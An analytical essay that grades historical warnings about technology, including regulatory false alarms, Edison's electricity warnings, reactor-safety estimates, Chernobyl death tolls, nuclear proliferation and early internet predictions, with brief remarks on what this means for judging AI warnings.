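*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) systematically checked alleged false alarms in health and the environment. The study tested an objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may restrict something before anyone has proved it dangerous. Critics say the principle leads to a great deal of pointless regulation. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the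 European Environment Agency, gives the full list of cases.

They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", followed up references, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of works. Nearly a third appear in *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a catalogue by Lieberman and Kwon for the American Council on Science and Health.

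Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a genuine "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions:

- regulators suspected a risk and took action to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label;
- later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

To judge the evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies, and then for journal articles. If the reviews disagreed and there was no widely accepted explanation for the disagreement, they did not accept the case. The table shows the results for the 88 cases.

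| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | There is a hazard, and people or nature are exposed to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | Somebody raised an alarm, but regulators did not act | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics dismissed one risk and overlooked others | 7 | Nuclear power |
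| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False positive | The case meets both conditions | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives have little in common:

- *Swine flu.* In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme, because a rare nerve disease was at least five times as common among them as among other people. The epidemic never came.
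- *Saccharin.* In 1977 the United States required warning labels on this sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now agree that it doesn't have the same effect in people.
- *Food irradiation.* American regulators gave no new approvals for treating food with radiation from the late 1960s until the early 1980s. International reviews have found the food safe to eat.
- *Southern corn leaf blight.* In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had extra corn planted because it expected a crop disease to do as much damage as the year before. The disease returned but did much less, probably because of the weather.

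Two of these, the flu and the blight, were forecasts about diseases, so they have little bearing on warnings about technology.

Hansen and Tickner think that most of the decisions were reasonable at the time. If the flu had returned in the form people feared, it could have killed millions. But one member of the vaccine advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, and the committee never properly discussed this.

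They also argue that false alarms do less damage than missed ones, partly because regulators can catch a false alarm quickly. Swine flu supports the point about speed, since everyone knew within a year that the epidemic had not come. Food irradiation is a counterexample, because regulators took more than a decade to change course.

### Disputes over the grading

Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed checking the record but objected to the study's criteria. He argued that they label many highly uncertain risks as real when nobody has demonstrated any harm. For example, the study treated the deliberately cautious assumptions that regulators often make about a substance's danger as true values. It also took assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified, and treated statistical associations as proof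 of cause. Such criteria would class even a nonexistent risk as real, which could explain why the study found so few false positives.

The published criteria partly support Cox. Hansen and Tickner require at least 67 percent confidence before they call a risk absent, but they state no level of confidence for calling it real, which requires "hazard and exposure".

They also count a risk as real even if it was much smaller than people had feared. Critics had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A US government programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage, but that some sensitive ones did, especially those high in the eastern mountains. The risk was therefore real, though a prediction of widespread forest death would have been wrong.

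Cox's criticism can't invalidate all 28 cases counted as real risks, however, because they include lung cancer from second-hand smoke, damage to the ozone layer and global warming.

The Scientific Alliance raised a different objection in a commentary on Cambridge Network's website. Under Hansen and Tickner's definition, a campaign that spreads fear of something harmless for years is not a false positive unless regulators act. The MMR vaccine is the clearest case. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link, but for a time fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Because health agencies never stopped recommending the vaccine, Hansen and Tickner classed the case as an unregulated alarm rather than a false positive, even though the warning was plainly wrong. (The Alliance wrongly reports that they left the case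 undecided.)

Hansen and Tickner suggest that the count is also low because regulators try hard to avoid acting on false alarms, and so miss real dangers. If so, the four cases mainly show how reluctant regulators are to act. Most warnings could be wrong and there would still be few false positives, as long as regulators ignored the wrong ones.

### From 4.5 percent to 39 percent

The share of false alarms depends heavily on which cases one counts.

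| Method of counting | False alarms | Total cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner's definition | 4 | 88 | 4.5% |
| Leaving out the 32 undecided cases | 4 | 56 | 7.1% |
| Also counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false | 15 | 56 | 27% |
| Also counting the 7 "too narrow" cases as false | 22 | 56 | 39% |

The second row is fairer than the first, because an undecided case is not evidence that a warning was right. The third row fits the question about warnings better than the second, because a warning can be false whether or not a regulator believed it. But 27 percent is probably a little too high, because the unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of the women who used it.

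The last row is a generous upper limit. Some alarms in the "too narrow" group, such as the one linking second-hand smoke to breast cancer, may well have been wrong about the particular harm they named. But nuclear power is also in that group, and Hansen and Tickner think fear of a major accident was reasonable.

If Cox is right, the share of false alarms rises further. If half of the 28 real risks should have been classed as undecided, for example, the third row would have 15 false alarms among 42 cases, or 36 percent.

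The 32 undecided cases matter even more. If all of them turned out to be real risks, the 15 false alarms would be 17 percent of the 88 cases. If all of them turned out to be false alarms, the total would be 47, or 53 percent.

### Why the list can't supply a base rate

The list includes only cases that someone had publicly called a false alarm, so these percentages don't measure how often warnings in general prove false. Most warnings are never called false alarms, either because the harm was obvious or because people forgot the warning.

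Hansen and Tickner could reply that this makes their finding stronger. Critics of regulation had an incentive to pick their best examples, yet only four qualified as real false alarms. If the critics' selection favored real false alarms, warnings in general would be even more reliable than the list suggests.

The reply works only if false alarms were more likely than sound warnings to get onto the list, and the opposite could be true. Critics write about disputes that still matter, and people soon stop disputing a fear that has obviously come to nothing, such as the fear that novels cause insanity.

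The share of false alarms in a list of past warnings can differ widely from the share among all warnings. Suppose people issued 1,000 warnings, of which 600 were false, and critics listed 15 of the false ones and 41 of the others. False alarms would make up 27 percent of the list, although the true rate was 60 percent. If only 100 of the 1,000 warnings had been false, the true rate would have been 10 percent, but critics could still have listed 15 false warnings and 41 others. Someone who saw only the list could not tell which rate was correct.

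### Leaded petrol and asbestos

Selecting cases the other way gives the opposite impression. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, published in 2001, contained only missed alarms, so a base rate taken from it would imply that every warning comes true. Its editors had invited industry representatives to send in examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

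Leaded petrol shows how people can miss a clear warning from experts. In 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after breathing fumes of tetraethyl lead, an additive meant to make petrol more efficient. Another 44 needed treatment, according to a newspaper report headed *Tetracthyl Lead*. New York City's Board of Health then banned the sale of petrol containing the additive (*Petrol Madness*, New Zealand Times, 1925).

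The ban was already in doubt by February. The physiologist Yandell Henderson (1925) wrote to the US Surgeon General that New York's Public Health Council had virtually authorised sales to the public, and that it was imperative to appoint a commission to investigate. Another expert argued that the only way to control the hazard was to stop the public from using lead. Emery Hayhurst, a scientist with industry links, sympathised with this view but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions" (quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, which collects old arguments against regulation).

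Leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades and poisoned large numbers of children. Alexander gives it as an example of something people worried about too little, which is true of the public and the authorities but not of Henderson.

The verdict on a warning can depend on when someone judges it. A reviewer in 1935 might well have called the lead scare a false alarm, and might even have listed New York City's ban as a needless regulation. The deaths in 1924 had been sudden and obvious, but lead from exhaust fumes did its damage slowly, and no one could see the harm by looking at a child.

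Asbestos was one of the missed alarms in the 2001 volume. The Scientific Alliance, which is generally hostile to the precautionary principle, accepts that people died because authorities failed to recognise the link to disease, but it considers a blanket ban excessive. Under such a ban, it says, householders who replace old ceilings containing only traces of asbestos have to treat the waste like the dangerous kind.

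Asbestos also appears twice among the 88 alleged false alarms. Hansen and Tickner classed asbestos in schools as a real risk and asbestos in hair dryers as an unregulated alarm. The same material can therefore support either side of the argument, depending on which use someone cites.

### Mazur's 31 warnings

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to a fair sample. He took 31 public controversies of 1948 to 1971 from a list by an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in *Resources*. Lawless published the list in 1977, so Mazur could not choose cases to suit a conclusion about how they had turned out. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* lists asbestos, DDT, thalidomide and X-rays among the cases.

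Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings valid and 13 false, so 58 percent were right. Even if these were a random sample of such warnings, the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent. The low end of that range is still far from "almost never".

The grading here is also open to dispute. Mazur considered the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner left it undecided. In their table, they cite him as a source for seven alleged false alarms but accept none as false alarms. They class two, mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG, as real risks.

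Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time judge which warnings were right. Warnings that reached the news as ordinary research from a recognised scientific institution were right more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen groups. Warnings were also more likely to be right if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health threats. The amount of publicity made no difference.

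These signs are only rough guides. Mazur himself discusses Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about DDT and other pesticides. She wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers had recently heard both a false alarm about cranberries and a justified one about thalidomide.

Warnings about AI don't fit neatly into Mazur's groups. Some come from published experiments at universities and companies and others from open letters, and nearly all now appear alongside a lot of other alarming news about AI.

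### Rules for grading a warning

To measure fairly how often warnings about technology prove right, researchers would have to choose their source before checking the outcomes. They could, for example, collect every warning about a new technology published in certain newspapers and journals over a fixed period. This sample would miss the harms that nobody foresaw, so they would need a second sample, of technologies rather than warnings, to find out how often serious harm occurs without warning.

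The disputes over past cases suggest several rules for the grading:

- Write down who was supposed to be harmed, how badly and by when. Sousa's fear of soulless children fails this test, since no evidence could show it to be right or wrong.
- Count a claim once, however many newspapers repeated it.
- Wait long enough for the harm to appear. One winter is enough for a flu epidemic, but lead poisoning took decades to become clear.
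- Grade the size of the harm as well as its existence, so that acid rain can count as a real but overstated danger.
- Put undecided cases, and harms that people may have averted by acting on the warning, in separate groups. Report the result with and without them.
- Judge separately whether the harm occurred, whether the technology was worth it, and whether the response was proportionate.
- Use several graders with different views and publish their disagreements. Ray Kurzweil and Dan Luu, for example, disagreed enormously about how many of Kurzweil's predictions had come true.

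Even a sample that followed all these rules would be more useful for judging ordinary harms from AI than extinction. Scientists could study many of the hazards on Mazur's list in animals or patients, but nobody can run comparable studies on an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Warnings that a technology will kill everyone would also be rare in any such sample, and they could not be graded in the usual way because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

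## Warnings about electricity and nuclear technology, and what happened

Warnings about electric wires date from the 1880s, and those about reactors and nuclear weapons from the 1950s and 1960s, so enough time has passed to compare most of them with what happened. A warning can prove right, partly right or wrong. It can also be undecidable, either because nobody can measure the harm or because people acted on the warning and may have prevented the harm.

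### Edison and the wires of New York

On October 11, 1889, a telegraph lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire above a Manhattan street and died in front of several thousand people. Telegraph wires normally carried too little power to hurt anyone, but this one was in contact with a high-voltage lighting wire. Three days later the editor of the *North American Review* asked Thomas Edison for an article on how to avoid such dangers. The editor wanted it before the public had "forgotten too much about the circumstances", according to telegrams copied in Edison's *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to North American Review*.

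In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, Edison counted nearly a hundred deaths so far and predicted many more as companies put up more wires. He was right that the total would rise. Electrocution killed 1,148 Americans in 1969, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). By then almost every home had electricity, and an American's chance of dying this way was about 1 in 160,000 a year. Electricity also replaced lighting gas, which was dangerous too. George Westinghouse, Edison's main competitor, replied in the same magazine that electric current had killed 5 people in New York in 1888 and lighting gas had killed 23.

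Edison also wanted to ban alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. He cited French experiments in which alternating current killed animals at just over 120 volts, while a steady current of 420 volts killed them only if the experimenter kept interrupting it. Later research confirmed that alternating current is more dangerous at the same voltage. But Edison was wrong to claim that it instantly killed any living body it passed through, since many people survive such shocks.

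Edison had a financial interest, because his company sold direct current at no more than 220 volts. About two years earlier, the Edison Electric Light Company had attacked its competitors in an 83-page pamphlet, *A warning from the Edison Electric Light Co*. Edison may still have believed what he wrote, since he had opposed his own company's purchase of patents for an alternating system. The New York Sun reported in *Edison Predicted It* that the president of New York's Board of Health agreed with him that the city should limit the strength of currents and inspect the equipment.

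Edison argued that companies used high voltages only to save money on copper and land. Forty 50-volt street lamps wired in a single circuit need 2,000 volts. Splitting them into four circuits of ten lowers this to 500 volts per circuit but, by his figures, takes two and a half times as much copper. He underrated how much high voltage matters over long distances. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, so the same wire loses only a quarter as much energy as heat. Transformers, which need alternating current, allowed companies to send power at high voltage and lower the voltage before it reached a house. Edison wanted to ban this system, but it became the usual way to provide the low voltages he wanted indoors.

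He was also sure that burying the wires would only move the deaths to "man-holes, houses, stores, and offices", because no known insulation would last. New York buried them anyway, manufacturers developed better insulation, and the wave of deaths he expected never came. But the danger he described was real. In 2004, Jodie Lane died in Manhattan after stepping on a metal cover that a faulty underground cable had electrified.

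### Fires, nerves and jobs

Fire insurers had a strong incentive to judge the dangers of electricity correctly, because they paid for the damage. New York's insurers issued safety rules for electric lighting in 1881, and the first National Electrical Code followed in 1897. Such codes required insulation, fuses that cut off an overloaded circuit, and later grounding, which gives stray current a safe path. From the 1970s they also required devices that cut the power within a fraction of a second if current leaks, for example through a person's body. Annual electrocution deaths in the United States had fallen below 500 by 2000, although people used far more electricity than in 1969. The codes probably caused much of this decline.

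The codes reduced fires but did not eliminate them. The National Fire Protection Association estimates that electrical faults were involved in about 46,700 American home fires a year between 2015 and 2019, and that these fires killed about 390 people a year. The insurers were right about the danger, though nobody knows how many fires candles and gas lamps would have caused instead.

Warnings about health are harder to grade. In 1881 the neurologist George Beard listed the telegraph among the causes of an epidemic of nervous exhaustion in America. Doctors no longer use his diagnosis, and no records from the time could separate the telegraph's effect from those of railways, newspapers and the other causes he listed. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children in Denver who died of cancer had lived near power lines carrying heavy currents more often than other children had.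 Later studies found that the children most exposed to magnetic fields, fewer than 1 percent of all children, had leukaemia at about twice the usual rate. Researchers still don't know whether the fields are the cause.

In February 1928, after a decade in which factories had rapidly electrified, the *New York Times* ran an article by Evans Clark headed "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands". Electricity did eliminate some jobs, such as lighting gas lamps, but the warning was wrong about employment as a whole. Mass unemployment followed within a few years, mainly because of the Great Depression, and it disappeared during the Second World War even though the machines remained.

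### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of the worst accident it could imagine. In this scenario a reactor lost its cooling water, and then the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the AEC estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage. Experts put the odds at about one in a million per reactor per year, but the AEC admitted that nobody would ever know them exactly.

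The warning proved partly right. Chernobyl and Fukushima each caused far more than $7 billion in damage, even after adjusting for inflation, but no reactor accident has killed thousands of people within weeks.

Opponents of nuclear power often cited the 1957 study, so the AEC wanted a better estimate of the odds of an accident. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the three-year Reactor Safety Study. His team drew *event trees*, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. For each system they drew a *fault tree*, which traces that system's failure back to combinations of broken parts and human mistakes. Engineers had records of how often pumps and valves failed, so the team could estimate the odds of an accident that had not yet happened.

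The study estimated the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per *reactor-year* (one reactor running for one year), or 1 in 200 each year for a hundred reactors. It predicted that most melts would kill nobody, and that a hundred reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

That comparison counted only early deaths. The study's worst case also included 45,000 fatal cancers over fifty years, according to *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor* by CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power.

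A review committee praised the method but criticised the summary's "soothing tones" about very uncertain numbers, and the NRC disowned the summary. The NRC's historian recounts in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that Rasmussen's study regained its reputation two months later, when fuel melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. His team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major risks, and both contributed to the accident.

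### Counting core melts

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, listed eight commercial reactors whose fuel had melted by the end of 2012. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France, three at Fukushima in Japan, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany. The world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by then, an average of one melt every 1,906 reactor-years, which is about ten times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study.

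But the study covered only pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors of the kinds then operating in the United States. It therefore excluded the gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent and the Chernobyl reactor, a Soviet design with a graphite core. The table extends Raju's count to January 2026. By then, the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, had reported 20,551 reactor-years, and no more cores had melted. The last two totals are approximate, and the third row assumes that the two water-cooled types account for about four fifths of all reactor-years.

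| Reactors | Melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All commercial reactors, to 2012 | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 | 0.8 |
| All commercial reactors, to January 2026 | 8 | 20,551 | 1 in 2,569 | 1.0 |
| Pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors worldwide | 5 | about 16,000 | 1 in 3,200 | 0.8 |
| United States | 1 | about 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 |

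These rates suggest that the study was too optimistic, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. One tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima, so they count as one event, which leaves three independent events in the third row. If the study's rate were correct, the chance of three or more would be about 5 percent. Excluding Greifswald, which used a Soviet version of the pressurised-water reactor, leaves two events, and the chance of two or more would be about 19 percent. For American reactors alone, the chance of at least one melt would be about 22 percent. The study could therefore have been right about the reactors it described, though its rate was far too low for the world as a whole.

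Other counts differ because they use different definitions. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, counts three significant accidents in over 18,500 reactor-years, or one in about 6,200. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, some at experimental reactors, in 19,000 reactor-years. Its rate of one in 1,900 matches Raju's only by coincidence.

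After Fukushima, Thomas Cochran, a scientist at an environmental group, told a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 112-909*) that the worldwide rate of core damage was far higher than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers safe. The commission's goal is less than one instance per 10,000 reactor-years. But safety has improved, so the long-run average may overstate today's risk. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues studied near misses, mainly at Western reactors, in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. They found major improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent rate of core damage close to the industry's own estimates.

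Estimates like these can be badly wrong if they treat failures as independent. In 1966 General Electric reasoned that each of a reactor's three main safety systems would fail once in a hundred years, so all three would fail together once in a million years. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled twelve of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly twelve failing would be about one in 100 billion. Anyone who argues that AI is safe because several safeguards would all have to fail needs to show that no single event could defeat them all.

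### Estimates of deaths from Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 killed two workers, and 28 more people soon died of radiation sickness. Estimates of later deaths range from a few thousand to almost a million.

| Estimate | Deaths | Whose deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths | 30 | Plant staff and emergency workers |
| Chernobyl Forum (2005) | up to 4,000 | The 600,000 or so people with the highest exposure |
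| World Health Organization (2006) | up to 9,000 | People in the most contaminated parts of Belarus, Ukraine and Russia, including those above |
| Cardis and colleagues (2006) | about 16,000 | Europeans, up to 2065 |
| Fairlie and Sumner (2006) | 30,000 to 60,000 | People worldwide |
| Greenpeace (2006) | about 93,000 | Cancer deaths, estimated from Belarusian cancer statistics |
| Yablokov and colleagues (2009) | 985,000 | People worldwide, from all causes, up to 2004 |

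Most of the middle estimates assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to the radiation dose, with no safe minimum. Researchers add up everyone's doses, measured in person-sieverts, and multiply the total by the risk per sievert. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner used a worldwide total of 600,000 person-sieverts, which gives 30,000 to 60,000 deaths at a risk of 5 to 10 percent per sievert. Most of the people exposed received tiny doses, and no study can show whether such doses kill anyone. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) puts the World Health Organization's estimate at about 9,000 deaths and calls it disputed. Even that many deaths would be very hard to detect among the other cancer deaths in the region.

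Yablokov and colleagues compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions and attributed the difference to radiation. Critics objected that poverty, alcohol, and other causes could explain much of the difference, so their estimate is the least reliable. The best-established later harm is thyroid cancer. UN scientists attribute to the accident about 5,000 cases among people who were children or teenagers at the time, and most patients survived.

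The evacuation at Fukushima did more harm than the radiation. Visualizing Energy reports that more than 2,200 evacuees died of causes such as stress, illness after hospitals closed, and suicide. Japan has attributed one worker's death to radiation, and one estimate puts later cancer deaths at about 130. Someone who had warned only about radiation would have failed to predict most of the deaths.

### Too cheap to meter

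In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Three years earlier Guy Suits, the head of research at General Electric, had warned that atomic power would be expensive for a long time. Suits was right about the United States. Uranium fuel is fairly cheap, but nuclear plants are expensive to build, and customers also have to pay for the power lines. The 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times what utilities had estimated. Some of Strauss's defenders say he was thinking of fusion, which joins atomic nuclei instead of splitting them, but fusion has not produced cheap electricity either.

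South Korea's nuclear construction costs fell for decades, so *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics Post Fukushima*, a critic's account, is too sweeping when it says that rising costs have troubled nuclear power throughout its history. Delays are still common. An industry survey cited in pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025) found that at least 22 of the roughly 60 reactors under construction worldwide were behind schedule.

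AI Impacts notes that American utilities had already cancelled many planned nuclear plants before the Three Mile Island accident, though people often blame the industry's decline there on the fear that followed it. The Reactor Safety Study had considered the possibility of 1,000 reactors operating by 2000, but the whole world had 415 in January 2026.

### Kennedy, Snow and the spread of the bomb

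In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Five countries had tested a bomb by 1970, and India tested one in 1974. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons but probably had them by 1970, which would make the totals six in 1970 and seven in 1975. Only ten countries have ever had nuclear weapons, fewer than Kennedy feared for 1975.

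But Kennedy had said this would happen "unless we are successful" in the test ban negotiations then under way. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all began work towards a bomb and gave it up. American pressure and promises of protection also discouraged countries from building weapons, so nobody can say how many would have built them without the treaties. Kennedy's numbers did not come true, but we can't tell whether they would have if the negotiations had failed.

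In December 1960, C. P. Snow, a British novelist trained as a physicist, told American scientists it was certain that, unless governments agreed to restrict nuclear weapons, China and several other countries would have them within six years and some of the bombs would go off within ten.

China tested its first bomb in 1964, but several other countries did not follow by 1966. No country used a nuclear weapon in war in the 1960s, and no accident caused a nuclear explosion. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

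Although Snow could have replied that the test ban was the kind of agreement he had wanted, it allowed underground tests and set no limit on the number of weapons, so most of the danger he described remained. His forecast was wrong because he had called the outcome certain. If he had given an even chance of an explosion, ten years without one would have been weak evidence against him.

### The grades

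The table is a hand-picked list of well-known warnings, so the share that proved right can't serve as a base rate. Three of the eleven come from one article by Edison. The warnings about electrocution, fire and cost were the most accurate, and all three came from people who knew the technology well and were extrapolating from problems they could already see. The last two rows are reassurances, which deserve the same scrutiny as warnings.

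| Type | Claim | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | More wires will mean more electrocutions | Edison, 1889 | Right |
| Accidents | Alternating current is too deadly to use | Edison, 1889 | Partly right: it is more dangerous than direct current, but usable |
| Accidents | Burying the wires will increase the danger | Edison, 1889 | Wrong |
| Accidents | Electric lighting will cause fires | New York's fire insurers, 1881 | Right |
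| Accidents | A reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage | AEC, 1957 | Partly right: the damage was greater, but early deaths were far fewer |
| Health | The telegraph helps to cause nervous exhaustion | Beard, 1881 | Undecidable |
| Health | Power lines may cause cancer in children | Wertheimer and Leeper, 1979 | Undecidable so far |
| Jobs | Machines will leave workers idle | Clark, 1928 | Partly right: some jobs disappeared, but work as a whole did not |
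| Cost | Atomic power will be expensive | Suits, 1951 | Right for the United States |
| War | There may be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 | Kennedy, 1963 | Undecidable, because people acted on the warning |
| War | Nuclear bombs will go off within ten years | Snow, 1960 | Wrong |
| Reassurance | A core will melt once in 20,000 reactor-years | NRC, 1975 | Undecidable for American reactors, and far too low a rate for the world |
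| Reassurance | Electricity will be too cheap to meter | Strauss, 1954 | Wrong |

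## Warnings about the internet and crypto, and what happened

Early critics of the internet and crypto often predicted that the technology would fail because people would have little use for it, and also warned that it would do harm. A critic can be badly wrong about the failure and right about the harm, so this section grades the two claims separately, using the same grades as for electricity and nuclear technology.

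### Elon University's collections

The largest set of early claims is Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, with more than 4,200 statements from about 1,000 people. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates. They spent a month listing 200 well-known internet figures, then eight months searching books, newspapers and the web for predictions from 1990 to 1995. They kept every prediction they found, whoever made it. Elon University acknowledges that Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, the head of the MIT Media Lab, are slightly over-represented, because both wrote whole books of predictions.

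The Elon University students collected predictions without regard to how they had turned out, as a fair sample requires. The university didn't grade them because in 2003 it was too soon to judge most of them, so the database has no success rate. *Imagining the Internet* (Anderson, 2005) describes the range of views. Most people were in favour of the internet. Others predicted the death of books, television, taxes and commuting, and a few expected intelligent machines to wipe out humanity.

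*Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), a smaller Elon study, looked more closely at 244 predictions from 1993 to 1995, many of them from *The New York Times* and *Wired*. Most were too vague to test, except those that gave numbers. Negroponte guessed that a billion people would be online by 2000, and Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet, said 300 million by the end of the decade. The total in 2000 was about 400 million.

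Book and Frontani found few predictions about security or privacy. People in their sample expected to email their families, but nobody foresaw the financial crisis at the US Postal Service. Book and Frontani describe spam as a focus of early predictions in one chapter, but write in the conclusion that it came up only once. One engineer warned that widespread spam would "destroy the Network". He was partly right, since most email was spam by the late 2000s, but filters kept email usable.

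Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020) later checked eight trends from expert surveys conducted between 2005 and 2011. The researchers chose those trends after the fact, so the results can't provide a base rate either.

### Stoll's essay, claim by claim

Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist, had been online for two decades when *Newsweek* published his essay "The Internet? Bah!" in February 1995. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints it in full. The table grades nine of the essay's claims about what the internet and computers would fail to do.

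| Stoll's claim | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No online database will replace the daily newspaper | Most American readers moved online, and thousands of papers closed | Wrong |
| People won't buy books and newspapers over the internet | Amazon began selling books online that year | Wrong |
| People won't order air tickets or shop from catalogues online | Alaska Airlines was selling tickets online by December | Wrong |
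| Online business can't work without salespeople | Shoppers managed without them | Wrong |
| Workers won't telecommute | Americans worked about 7 percent of paid days at home in 2019, and over a quarter after the pandemic | Wrong, but it took 25 years |
| Shops won't become obsolete | About 85 percent of American retail sales were still offline in 2023 | Right |
| No CD-ROM can replace a competent teacher | Many pupils fell behind when schools taught online during the pandemic | Right |
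| Computers will do little for classrooms | A large trial of free laptops in rural Peru found no gain in maths or reading | Partly right |
| No network will change how government works | Most Americans file taxes online, but legislatures work much as before | Partly right |

Many of Stoll's mistakes came from treating the internet's faults in 1995 as permanent. He had searched for 15 minutes without finding the date of the Battle of Trafalgar, and he saw no trustworthy way to send money over the internet. Both complaints were fair, but engineers were already working on the problems. The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, ‘Newsweek’ takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017) notes that the search engine AltaVista appeared by the end of that year.

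The essay's warnings of harm were more accurate. Stoll complained about harassment and anonymous threats, and about a mass of unedited data in which readers couldn't tell what to ignore. Both problems grew. The investment firm a16z quoted the passage about unedited data as an example of misplaced doubt, although it is one of the parts that held up best. Stoll also thought networks would isolate people, which *Newsweek* called "semi-true" when it graded the essay in 2017. That claim can't be judged, because he didn't say how much isolation he expected.

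People have also made Stoll sound more extreme than he was in print. The Hustle reports that he expected the internet to die after 1996, but his essay doesn't say that. He did dismiss it as a fad in a 1995 radio interview, according to MPR News' *The Internet will be a fad, claimed scientist in ’95* (2012). The prediction that the internet would collapse in 1996 came from Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for connecting computers. When it didn't collapse, he blended his column and ate it in front of an audience.

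### Privacy, security and jobs

Stoll also misjudged privacy, but there he was too optimistic. In other writing from 1995, collected in Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll*, he expected "simple obscurity" and the cost of finding information to protect people. Both protections disappeared once companies could gather and search personal data cheaply.

The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin warned in 1994 that data banks would open people's medical, financial and eventually genetic records to employers, insurers and advertisers, according to Elon University. She was right about much of this, but in 2008 the United States barred employers and health insurers from using genetic information against people, which may have averted some of the harm. Stewart Baker, a lawyer whom Book and Frontani quote, thought the biggest threats to privacy would come from "what we reveal willingly". This describes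 social media well, though social media hardly existed at the time.

The most accurate early warning about security came from a National Research Council committee of experts. *Computers at Risk* (1991) warned that attacks and failures would increase as computers became more connected, and that they could cause economic and even human losses. The committee also explained that the market would not solve the problem because few buyers understood security, which gave sellers little reason to provide it, and because one user's carelessness could expose everyone on the same network.

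All of this happened. In 2017 Russian military malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through company networks and did about $10 billion of damage. In 2024 criminals disabled the computer systems of a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital later found that the delay in test results had contributed to a patient's death. Complaints to the FBI about internet crime rose from 288,000 in 2015 to more than a million in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*.

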